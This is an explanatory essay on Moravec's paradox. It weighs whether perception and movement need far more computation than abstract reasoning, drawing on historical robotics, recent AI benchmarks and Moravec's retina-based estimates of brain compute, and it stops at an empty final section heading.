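# Moravec's paradox and the computing cost of abstract reasoning compared with perception and movement

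## What did Moravec claim, and how does it become an argument about computing power?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines do well at tasks people find intellectually hard, such as algebra and chess, but badly at perceiving and moving, which people find easy. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* contains its best-known statement. He attributed the pattern to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and people have been doing mathematics for only a tiny fraction of that time.

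Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and argue that if most of the brain exists to see, move and run a body, then a machine that only plans and does science could leave most of it out and might need far less computing power than a whole brain. This affects estimates of how soon a machine could become capable enough to be dangerous, and how much hardware it would need. Moravec supplied most of the material for this argument but did not accept its conclusion.

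### The observation and its setting

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that computers reach adult level fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility (quoted in Gurevich and Blass, 2024, *On logic and generative AI*). He was reporting some twenty years of laboratory experience. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Researchers at MIT and Stanford then attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) called the results a shock in *The Universal Robot*. The reasoning programs had worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

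Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, described two robots from around 1970 that show the gap in detail. One was Shakey, at the research institute SRI, which used a planning program called STRIPS. STRIPS built plans from primitive actions, each listed with its required conditions and its consequences, and could revise a plan when something went wrong. Told to push a block that turned out to be on a platform, Shakey had to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up it and push the block off. Fourteen years later, Moravec still called STRIPS unmatched. But Shakey's vision system worked only among clean walls and a few large, smooth objects, and it needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp.

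That comparison was not quite fair, since Shakey's builders cared about reasoning and left most of the vision code to staff engineers and undergraduates, who wrote it inefficiently. Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, is better evidence because the project focused on perception from the start. The Cart took five hours to cross a cluttered room, moving a metre at a time and computing for about 15 minutes before each move.

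Other researchers had come to much the same view. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, spent several years with Seymour Papert and their students on a robot that built towers from children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he reported that everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." Minsky argued that people cannot trust their offhand judgments about which of their abilities are simple, because conscious attention goes mainly to what works badly.

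One of Minsky's examples doesn't fit a neat division between thinking and moving. He described how hard it was to stop the program from building the top of the tower with a block taken from the tower itself. A robot that saw perfectly well could still make this mistake, because avoiding it takes planning and common sense. Minsky's "easy things" therefore include some reasoning, and an AI that only plans and doesn't see or move would still face some of them.

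Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned the observation into a research programme to build machines that sense and act without explicit reasoning. He took insects as his model. In remarks reproduced in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his work, he pointed out that an insect flies and navigates with only a hundred thousand neurons, so it cannot be doing the elaborate symbolic mathematics that roboticists were then using to move limbs.

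### Three claims under one name

People who cite Moravec's paradox may mean that perception and movement are harder to program than reasoning, or that they take more computation to run, or that evolution has been optimising them for longer. Moravec believed all three of these separate claims, but the argument about computing power depends on the one about computation.

Moravec and John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec wrote his thesis, agreed that machine vision was poor but disagreed about whether the main obstacle was programming or computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) blamed the hardware, which he estimated was a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the functions "for which humans are specially wired". McCarthy had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW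 POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if they were programmed well enough, and that without better ideas even a billion times the power might not be enough. He allowed, however, that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

Moravec disagreed because of what he saw in his own work. A single camera image held a million points. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that his computer took seconds to touch every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does vastly more than this every tenth of a second.

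A skill can be hard to program yet need little computing power. An insect has about a hundred thousand neurons, roughly a millionth of the human total. In 1991 Moravec estimated that the computers controlling the best robots were just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system, yet those robots were spray-painting and spot-welding cars, and none could move around in the world as a bee does. If his estimate was right, the hardware was already sufficient and only the program was missing. Computing pi, conversely, is easy to program but can take a lot of computation. The procedure is short and well understood, but in 1989 a new computer ran for a few months to calculate pi past a billion decimal places.

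The amount of computation a robot needs to navigate also depends on its method. One of the Cart's successors, a tricycle robot called Neptune, could navigate by cameras or by a ring of 24 sonar rangefinders. Moravec (1984) reports in *Mobile Robots* that the sonar was less precise but needed about a tenth of the computation. So no single figure covers the computation needed to navigate across a room, and any claim that perception takes a lot of computation has to specify how good the perception must be.

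Moravec used evolution to explain the rest. In *Robots That Rove* he wrote that sensory and muscle control had developed over a billion years and common sense over about a million, and he called deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick" that culture had developed over a few thousand years. In *Mind Children* he put the age of abstract thought at perhaps just under 100,000 years, but the argument works with either date. He argued that natural selection had had time to make seeing efficient, but not algebra. He illustrated this inefficiency with addition. A person manages less than one sum a second, but about a thousand neurons, one hundred-millionth of the brain's total, could add a thousand numbers a second if they were wired like an engineer's adding circuit. A whole brain organised that way would do sums a hundred thousand times faster than an average computer of 1984.

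If that is right, human vision is harder for a programmer to match than human reasoning, because the machinery for vision is already close to efficient and the machinery for reasoning is very poorly designed. But addition is the example that most favours this argument. Moravec estimated in 1991 that average computers beat people at arithmetic by a factor of a million but only matched them at chess and theorem proving. Science might resemble addition, chess, or neither. In Gurevich and Blass's article, which is written as a dialogue, a former student does not accept that slow, deliberate thinking is intrinsically easy.

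### Neurons, FLOP/s and the four premises

Neurons signal each other across junctions called synapses, and learning works largely by changing how strongly each synapse transmits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

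Compute means the number of elementary calculations a task takes, or the rate at which hardware can do them. Moravec measured the rate in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where one instruction is a step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. In *Rise of the Robots*, he recalled that robotics researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had about one MIPS to work with. AI researchers now usually count floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers that may have a fractional part. Most current AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic units. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, and they roughly correspond to synapse strengths in a brain.

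Training compute is the computation used to find good values for those parameters. Running compute is the computation the finished system uses each time it works. A system that needs little compute to run may have needed a very large amount to train.

The argument about computing power, in a reconstruction that goes beyond anything Moravec wrote down, has four premises:

1. Most of the brain's neural computation serves perception, movement and the regulation of the body.
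2. Planning and science do not need that part.
3. What remains can work alone.
4. Software can match the brain's efficiency on what remains.

An AI that can plan and do science, and so could be dangerous, may therefore need far less compute than a whole brain.

The size of the saving comes from a short calculation. Let *B* be the compute of a whole brain, *f* the fraction of it that planning and science really need, and *e* the efficiency of software relative to the brain, so that *e* = 1 means they are equal. The AI then needs

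*B* × *f* / *e*.

If a tenth of the brain were enough and software were as efficient as the brain, the AI would need a tenth of a brain's compute. If software were ten times less efficient, it would need a whole brain's compute. The first three premises are about *f* and the fourth is about *e*. Moravec later estimated *B* at about 100 trillion calculations per second by extrapolating from the retina.

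This argument concerns the computing power needed to run a mind that can already reason. The brain's anatomy shows how much tissue is at work in an adult, but little about what it took to produce an adult who can do science, which included a long evolutionary history and a childhood of looking at and handling things. Someone who accepts the argument can grant that this training was enormous and still hold that the resulting system for reasoning is small.

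Premises 2 and 3 look alike, but one can fail without the other. Even if no visual machinery is active while someone works on a proof, the active part of the brain might be useless by itself, because it depends on other parts to select what to attend to or to put the problem in a usable form. People did this for the early reasoning programs. Carnegie Mellon's chess computers played at grandmaster level when somebody entered the moves on a keyboard, and Moravec observed that reasoning programs generally worked from small amounts of clear, correct information that people had prepared. The AI in the argument would also need a source of information, whether text, instruments or human assistants.

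The words "and so able to be dangerous" depend on a separate assumption, that a system without a body can act on the world. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni defended a similar view in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, since operating systems and databases are real environments in which a software agent can work.

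Programming difficulty becomes relevant again in premise 4. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) described a tradeoff between ingenuity and computation. A programmer can copy the brain neuron by neuron, which takes little insight into how it thinks but a great deal of computation. A program that reproduces what the brain does at a much higher level could need far less computation but be far harder to devise. He allowed that humanlike intelligence could perhaps already run on the computers of 2000 in some highly abstract form, though finding it might take world-class geniuses their whole lives. On this view, a small reasoning machine might be possible long before anyone knows how to program one.

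### The thinnest veneer

*Ripples and Puddles* is also where Moravec came closest to stating the compute argument himself. He compared calculation and other procedural thought to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, possible only when the turbulence dies down. In his account, clerks find arithmetic tiring mostly because they have to suppress everything else in their minds. He wrote that it is "much easier to discard the pesky abyss altogether", as an abacus or a calculator does.

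But he was talking about clerical work, and he describes mathematics and invention differently in the same essay. He writes that a deep ability to see points, lines and symmetries guides geometric proofs, and that creative work owes more to "upwellings from the deep" than to any explicit procedure. If scientific discovery depends mostly on these upwellings, an AI without the unconscious processes behind them lacks what matters most for discovery. Moravec was blunter in an exchange with commentators published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He said McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Most intuitive intelligence, he said, was unconscious and required trillions of operations per second and a vast store of accumulated knowledge.

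Both sides can find support in the most famous lines of *Mind Children*. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and a few sentences later said that abstract thought "is not all that intrinsically difficult". Believers in the compute argument read this as an estimate of size, and infer that such a thin layer should need little computing power. Between those two remarks, however, Moravec said that reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" much older and more powerful sensorimotor knowledge, or knowledge of how to perceive and move. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes this dependence when she quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She uses it to argue that AI researchers underestimate the unconscious part of thought, and goes on to dispute the old assumption that intelligence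 can be separated from the body.

How much the clause about support weakens the argument depends on what kind of support Moravec meant. He may have meant that a person planning an experiment is using the machinery of sight and movement at that moment. In that case premise 2 is false and the saving in computing is smaller. Or he may have meant that reasoning draws on what people learned about objects, space and cause by living in a body. A machine would still need that knowledge, but it might store it compactly or get it from another source, and most of the added computing would happen during training. Moravec's word was "knowledge", which fits the second, less damaging reading better. But his demand for trillions of operations per second fits the first better, because stored facts do not need that kind of speed unless something is constantly working on them.

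## Are tasks that are easy for people really the hard ones for machines?

The argument about computing power starts from the idea that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, disputed this in January 2026 in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He wrote that AI researchers repeat the paradox as fact although nobody has tested it, and that it really describes which problems they find worth working on.

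### Four groups of tasks

To test the paradox, someone would have to take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. Narayanan's complaint is about the sample. If each scale has just two values, easy and hard, there are four groups, which his examples fill like this:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
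| **Hard for people** | Playing chess; searching the web | Identifying hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because programmers solve them every day, or tasks that are hard for both, because there is almost no progress to report. They focus on tasks that are hard for only one of the two. Soccer is hard for machines, but it is a good test for AI because people show that it can be done. Web search is easy for machines but hard for people, and it is worth a lot of money.

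A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, of which 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then +0.6, on a scale where +1 means they always agree and −1 means they are exact opposites. If researchers notice all 200 mismatches but only 20 tasks from each of the other two groups, the correlation among the tasks they notice is about −0.67.

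An earlier post on an internet forum attributed the paradox to memory instead of research priorities. Under what psychologists call the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn is more memorable than one that adds single digits. The post concluded that how hard a task is for people is roughly unrelated to how hard it is for computers.

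Narayanan's table is debatable because "hard for people" could mean hard to learn, slow or tedious, and some tasks would belong in different cells depending on which meaning is used. Soccer takes years to play well, for example, and searching through millions of documents by hand would be more slow than difficult.

Narayanan's best historical evidence is computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects in photographs. He warns that robotics could change just as abruptly, so it would be a mistake to assume that manual jobs are safe.

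But Narayanan's explanation of the timing supports Moravec's view about computing power. He says that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, and that the breakthrough had to wait for GPUs, graphics chips that do many calculations at once. If so, vision was hard partly because it needed more computation than anyone could supply, as Moravec had told McCarthy in the 1970s.

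### Erdil's evolutionary account

Selection may explain why people hear mostly about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, but it doesn't explain which tasks fall into each group. Seeing, walking and handling objects are mainly in the first group, and arithmetic and board games are mainly in the second. Researchers' tastes alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Moravec's own claim was also narrower than the slogan that what is easy for people is hard for machines. He compared intelligence tests with a one-year-old's skills, and the many dull tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, don't affect that comparison.

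Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to explain the pattern and make predictions from it in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He kept Moravec's appeal to evolution but changed how it works. Moravec had written that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. Erdil replied that the genome is too small to hold that much. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, while a brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, could hold something like 100 terabytes. Genes therefore can't set the strength of each synapse. They can set the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

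So evolution improved how well the brain learns to see and move. According to Erdil, it improved a skill most if the skill is old and doing it better brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Age alone isn't enough, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He suggests that communicating well was of little use to an animal whose companions communicated badly. General reasoning doesn't qualify because it is too recent. He concedes that his argument assumes evolution still had room to improve the old skills. If it reached the best possible design early, the extra time made no difference.

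He then explains why the paradox surprises people. When evolution has selected for a skill over a long time, everyone ends up about equally good at it. But people tend to judge how hard something is by how far the best performers outdo the rest. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, while nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. People therefore think mathematics is hard and walking is easy. Erdil turned this into a rule of thumb that the wider the gap between the median and the best among people with equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task.

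In December 2024 he expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and composing, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. His prediction about mathematics has held up well. By November 2026, AI had produced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

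It is less clear that evolution is the reason. Erdil's rule also depends on the amount of training data, and software engineering has plenty. In both mathematics and software, a computer can also check an AI's answers. Someone who had never heard of Moravec could have predicted both successes on those grounds. Skills that are recent in evolutionary terms but poorly documented, such as running a large company, would be a better test. Erdil expected a severe shortage of data on that skill, and thought AI would make managers more productive without replacing them.

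Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Moravec's paradox to the American labour market. AI models scored about 19,000 job tasks on how much human performance varies, how much data is available, how much unwritten know-how is involved and how far AI algorithms trail the brain's. Management and science were rated most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index that also used AI ratings. This is a check on the rating method, but it could just mean that language models rate jobs similarly, and it doesn't test the forecast against what happens to those jobs.

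### People and models on the same tests

Some of the data for the plot that Narayanan said was missing now exists. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with GPT, Claude and Gemini models on five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, Minesweeper and sudoku. Within each kind, the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72.

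Results for office work are more mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. The agents finished almost none of the longest tasks, but also often failed at tasks that people found easy.

The puzzle results contradict the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but not Moravec's claim, which was about different kinds of task and has to be tested by comparing them. Some sudokus can be harder than others for both people and machines, while sudoku as a whole is much easier for a machine than clearing a table.

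In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer and tested 18 models on them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only about 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly every time. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these mistakes than with mistakes involving text and symbols.

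The exam had 316 questions with images and 228 without (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), which accounts for some of that 73%. If the models attempted every question equally often, they got questions with images wrong about twice as often as those without. The largest group of visual errors Rojas lists is misjudged positions, directions and paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, followed by miscounting at 23%.

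The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions also illustrates Narayanan's point. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. These rules come close to selecting only questions that are "easy for people, hard for AI." The exam therefore can't show that easy tasks in general are hard for machines, and scores of 96% to 98% suggest that most of them aren't. The comparison between images and text is sounder, because both passed the same filter.

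Other vision tests show much wider gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used pictures that nobody can take in at a glance, such as a tangled rope that the viewer has to follow from end to end. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. A person keeps looking back at the rope, whereas these models encode the picture once and reason from that encoding.

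Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested what people and models infer from a scene, such as whether a car would fit a parking space. People scored 93.1%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. When Guo and colleagues sorted thousands of the models' failures by cause, 53% came from misreading what was visible, 41% from failing to infer something out of sight, and only 5% from faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models answered on every attempt that a library shelf had no space for two more books, though the gaps were visible.

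That 5% is the best support for Moravec in any of these tests, because the test separates perception from reasoning within the same tasks. But the designers had excluded anything that needed calculation or expert knowledge, so the reasoning was not very demanding. The gap is also closing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30% on the same test.

Models already beat people at some visual judgments. In *FlowBench* (2026), people were right 71.3% of the time on questions such as whether one object lay within a certain number of centimetres of another, and GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margin is only a rough guide. Perception covers too many abilities to be simply hard or easy for machines. Object recognition stopped being hard for them years ago, but they still have trouble following a rope or counting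 mugs.

### Is reasoning really the easy part?

Narayanan also doubts the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS, worked in small closed worlds with fixed rules and broke down on real problems. Reasoning in an open world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines. In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

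He suggests two causes, neither of them biological. The first is that an AI can play millions of games of chess and learn at once which ones it won, but it can't get instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. The second is that it can't reason beyond current medical knowledge.

The year's mathematical results fit the first of these better than they fit his general pessimism. Proving a famous conjecture is much more open-ended than playing chess, because there is no list of permitted ideas. But a computer can check the finished proof, while most research in biology or economics can't be checked this way. An AI that can do mathematics may still be unable to do much of what an experimental scientist does, and the argument about computing power depends on an AI that can do science generally.

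*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on messier work, with a median task that would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks. Agents forgot instructions they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They seldom had trouble clicking the right buttons or writing code. Stronger models have come out since, but the mistakes are still informative because none of them involves moving a body. They resemble the mistake Minsky's robot made when it took blocks from the bottom of its own tower.

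An Epoch AI podcast featuring Erdil extends Moravec's paradox to practical skills such as agency and common sense. On this view, some parts of planning are easy for machines and others are hard, so "planning and science" is not a reliable label for the kinds of thinking that are easy for them. Some of the skills the small reasoning AI would need could be as old as sight and as heavily optimised by evolution.

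At a more basic level, Narayanan questions whether "abstract" reasoning is a separate skill. Reasoning builds on abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a system may not be able to learn it without them. If he is right, planning and science do need the brain's older systems, and the second premise of the compute argument is false. He presents this as speculation, and the failures he describes don't settle it. Programs like STRIPS lacked common sense because their programmers had to supply every fact and rule by hand. This shows that reasoning takes a great deal of background knowledge, but not whether it also takes the systems used for seeing and moving.

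### Why robots lag behind

Robotics is still the clearest evidence for Moravec's paradox, though impressive videos make the gap hard to judge. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a setting arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Anyone can try a language model, but Newman says that no robot has been made available to the public in that way.

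Measured results depend heavily on the test. The best systems now succeed nearly 100% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks. But LIBERO starts each task from a prepared position, and *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) argues that this leaves out what a robot does after a failed grasp or a collision. The paper tests this with more than 2,000 scenarios built from such failures.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several general-purpose robot systems on tasks they had no special training for. Most were vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and instructions and output robot movements. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when the object the robot had to pick up was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside a container.

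These results support the compute argument if robots lag because movement takes an enormous amount of computation. There are at least three other explanations for the lag, and the first is a shortage of data. Language models learned from the web and a large share of all the books ever written, but nobody has a comparable store of recorded movements. In the podcast episode *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems*, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) discussed this "robot data gap" and why household humanoids may be decades away.

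Hands are another obstacle. According to Newman, the human hand has about two dozen independent ways to bend and some 17,000 touch sensors. A few robot hands match it in some respects, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Robot fingertips with thousands of tiny sensors don't stand up to heavy use. Brooks traces the difficulty back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst found it very hard to get a robot to handle objects.

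Robots also need to be very reliable. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error only about 36% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agent working on a computer, but that agent can often undo a mistake and try again, while a robot that breaks a glass cannot. Self-driving cars show how long it can take to become reliable enough. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan says that self-driving cars are now much safer than human drivers. If so, machines have overtaken people at a task that consists largely of seeing and steering.

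Robots also have far more computing power than they used to. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) describes "amazing amounts of compute" on board, and three-dollar chips that outperform the main processors of robots from 15 years earlier. If slow hardware were the main obstacle, as Moravec thought in 1978, the extra speed should have brought robots much closer to human skill.

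Computation is still part of the explanation, however. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 438 articles, lists heavy computing requirements and slow responses among the obstacles, along with scarce data and safety risks. A robot trying to catch a falling cup can't use a large model that takes ten seconds to produce the right answer.

The three other explanations also account for problems with movement better than problems with sight. A model that miscounts mugs in a photograph isn't limited by a robot hand, can't break anything, and has trained on an enormous number of images. It may miscount because too little computation goes into processing the image, or because its design encodes the image once and never returns to it, and the test scores can't show which is the cause.

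Scarce data alone could explain why robots are clumsy. A robot may have seen too few examples of grasping to do it well, even if grasping takes little computation once learned. Bees, for example, fly and navigate with very little computation.

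## How much more data and computation does perception take than deliberate thought?

Robots lag behind people for several reasons, so their clumsiness can't show how much computation perception takes. Moravec tried to estimate that directly by comparing the eye with computer programs that do a similar job. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) compared the information that people's senses take in with the information they act on. In both comparisons, perception looks far more demanding than deliberate thought. But Moravec counted calculations while Zheng and Meister counted information, and a task that involves little information can still take a lot of calculation.

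### The retina calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye. Some respond to light, and others compare the light in neighbouring places and at successive moments. The optic nerve carries the results to the brain through about a million fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that each fibre signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image.

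He knew roughly what the same job took on a computer. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch of a video image. The retina seems to deal with about ten images a second, so a computer that matched it would have to run

1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

which is 1,000 MIPS. By Moravec's reckoning the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS for a whole brain.

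This method doesn't require knowing how neurons compute. Paul Hughes, one of several readers who questioned Moravec's article in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), suggested that tiny structures inside each neuron might add a lot to its computing power. Moravec replied that he had started from what a whole retina achieves, so his estimate already included every mechanism that contributes to it. He was estimating the computing power that efficient programs would need to do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, not the power needed to copy each neuron.

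Seeing also involves much more than finding edges, and harder visual tasks need more computing power. In Moravec's experience with robots, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road. Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter took about 10,000 MIPS, ten times his figure for the retina.

### Is the retina typical brain tissue?

The weakest step is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that a piece of retina does as much computing as an equal-sized piece of any other brain tissue. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, objected that the retina is highly optimised and unusually regular. It also has to be nearly flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might fit much more computing into the same space. Sandberg added that the brain has only about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's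 total might be too small, but the neuron ratio implies that it is too large, because the ratio is smaller than Moravec's multiplier.

Moravec agreed that the retina was "untypical", and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a convincing counterpart in software. But he defended scaling by volume. Evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so he expected it to get as much computing as possible out of each unit of volume, however many neurons that took. He didn't know whether using the retina made his estimate for the brain too high or too low. The retina may pack in more computing than average tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, or less, because it has to be transparent.

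Moravec also seems to have got the retina's size wrong. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists an area of 1,094 square millimetres, more than ten times as much. Its entry *Thickness of retina* gives a range of 0.08 to 0.32 millimetres. With these figures, the retina's volume is between 0.09 and 0.35 cubic centimetres, and the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain Moravec assumed is only about 4,300 to 17,000 times as large. That cuts his estimate to between 4 and 17 million MIPS. Scaling by neurons instead, with 86 billion in the brain and 100 million in the retina, gives less than 1 million MIPS.

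Sandberg also made an estimate without using the retina. He estimated how many signals pass between small columns of neurons in the cortex each second, counted one instruction per signal, and arrived at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's total. Moravec objected that what matters is the final result of a computation, not the amount of switching that produces it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly ten times Moravec's figure, would more likely than not be enough.

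None of this changes the estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina itself, which is the part of the calculation that concerns perception. That estimate compares the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work.

### Two figures for thought, trillions of times apart

Moravec's article also contains two figures for thought. The first puts people's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, which means that someone working through a computer program by hand would complete less than one instruction a second. By this measure, a single retina outperforms deliberate calculation by more than a billion to one. But the figure measures only how fast people calculate, not how much of the brain is busy while they do it, and Moravec thought that the brain wastes nearly all its power when it does arithmetic.

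His second figure comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was worth

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions ≈ 3 million MIPS,

or about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He took the near-even match as support for the retina calculation.

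It is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by the same brain estimate that he wanted to confirm, and many other fractions would have seemed just as plausible. The result changes completely with the other ways of scaling up from the retina:

| How the brain is compared with the retina | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, in million MIPS | Deep Blue as a share of a brain |
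|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's volumes | 100,000 | 100 | 3% |
| Measured size of the retina | 4,300 to 17,000 | 4 to 17 | 18% to 70% |
| Number of neurons | 860 | 0.9 | 350% |

The last row implies that Deep Blue had three and a half times the computing power of Kasparov's brain. Zheng and Meister point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Kasparov made up for this with far better judgment than Deep Blue about which moves were worth considering, so he could play as well as the machine with far less computation.

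Moravec's two figures for thought differ by a factor of about three trillion, so any comparison between thought and perception depends on the kind of thought. Chess on Deep Blue took as much computing as 3,000 retinas, but the retina is only the start of seeing. Moravec later put the visual cortex, which analyses what the eyes send, at ten billion neurons. At his figure of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, it would need about 10 million MIPS. By his numbers, human vision takes perhaps three times as much computing as championship chess did on Deep Blue, a much smaller gap than the billion-to-one figure suggests.

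Another example in Moravec's article suggests that reasoning takes much less computation. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 150 trillion instructions. A computer imitating one retina would execute that many in 42 hours, and Moravec estimates that a whole brain does as much in a second and a half. One conjecture that happened to suit a search program doesn't represent all of mathematics, but it shows that some problems people have failed to solve take very little computation.

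Hanson questioned Moravec's wider claim that AI improves as fast as its hardware does, though he didn't dispute the retina calculation. Moravec's examples, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they expected slow computers to hold them back. Those researchers had chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained, and Hanson saw no reason why faster hardware should help much with those. Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computing power, but still thought hardware determined the pace of progress.

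If knowledge is what limits reasoning, a reasoning machine might need little computation to run, even if it took a lot to train. But Moravec thought people underrated scale. When another commentator called speed only one necessary condition for intelligence, Moravec asked whether a mouse, whose brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a human's, could achieve human intelligence.

### Ten bits a second

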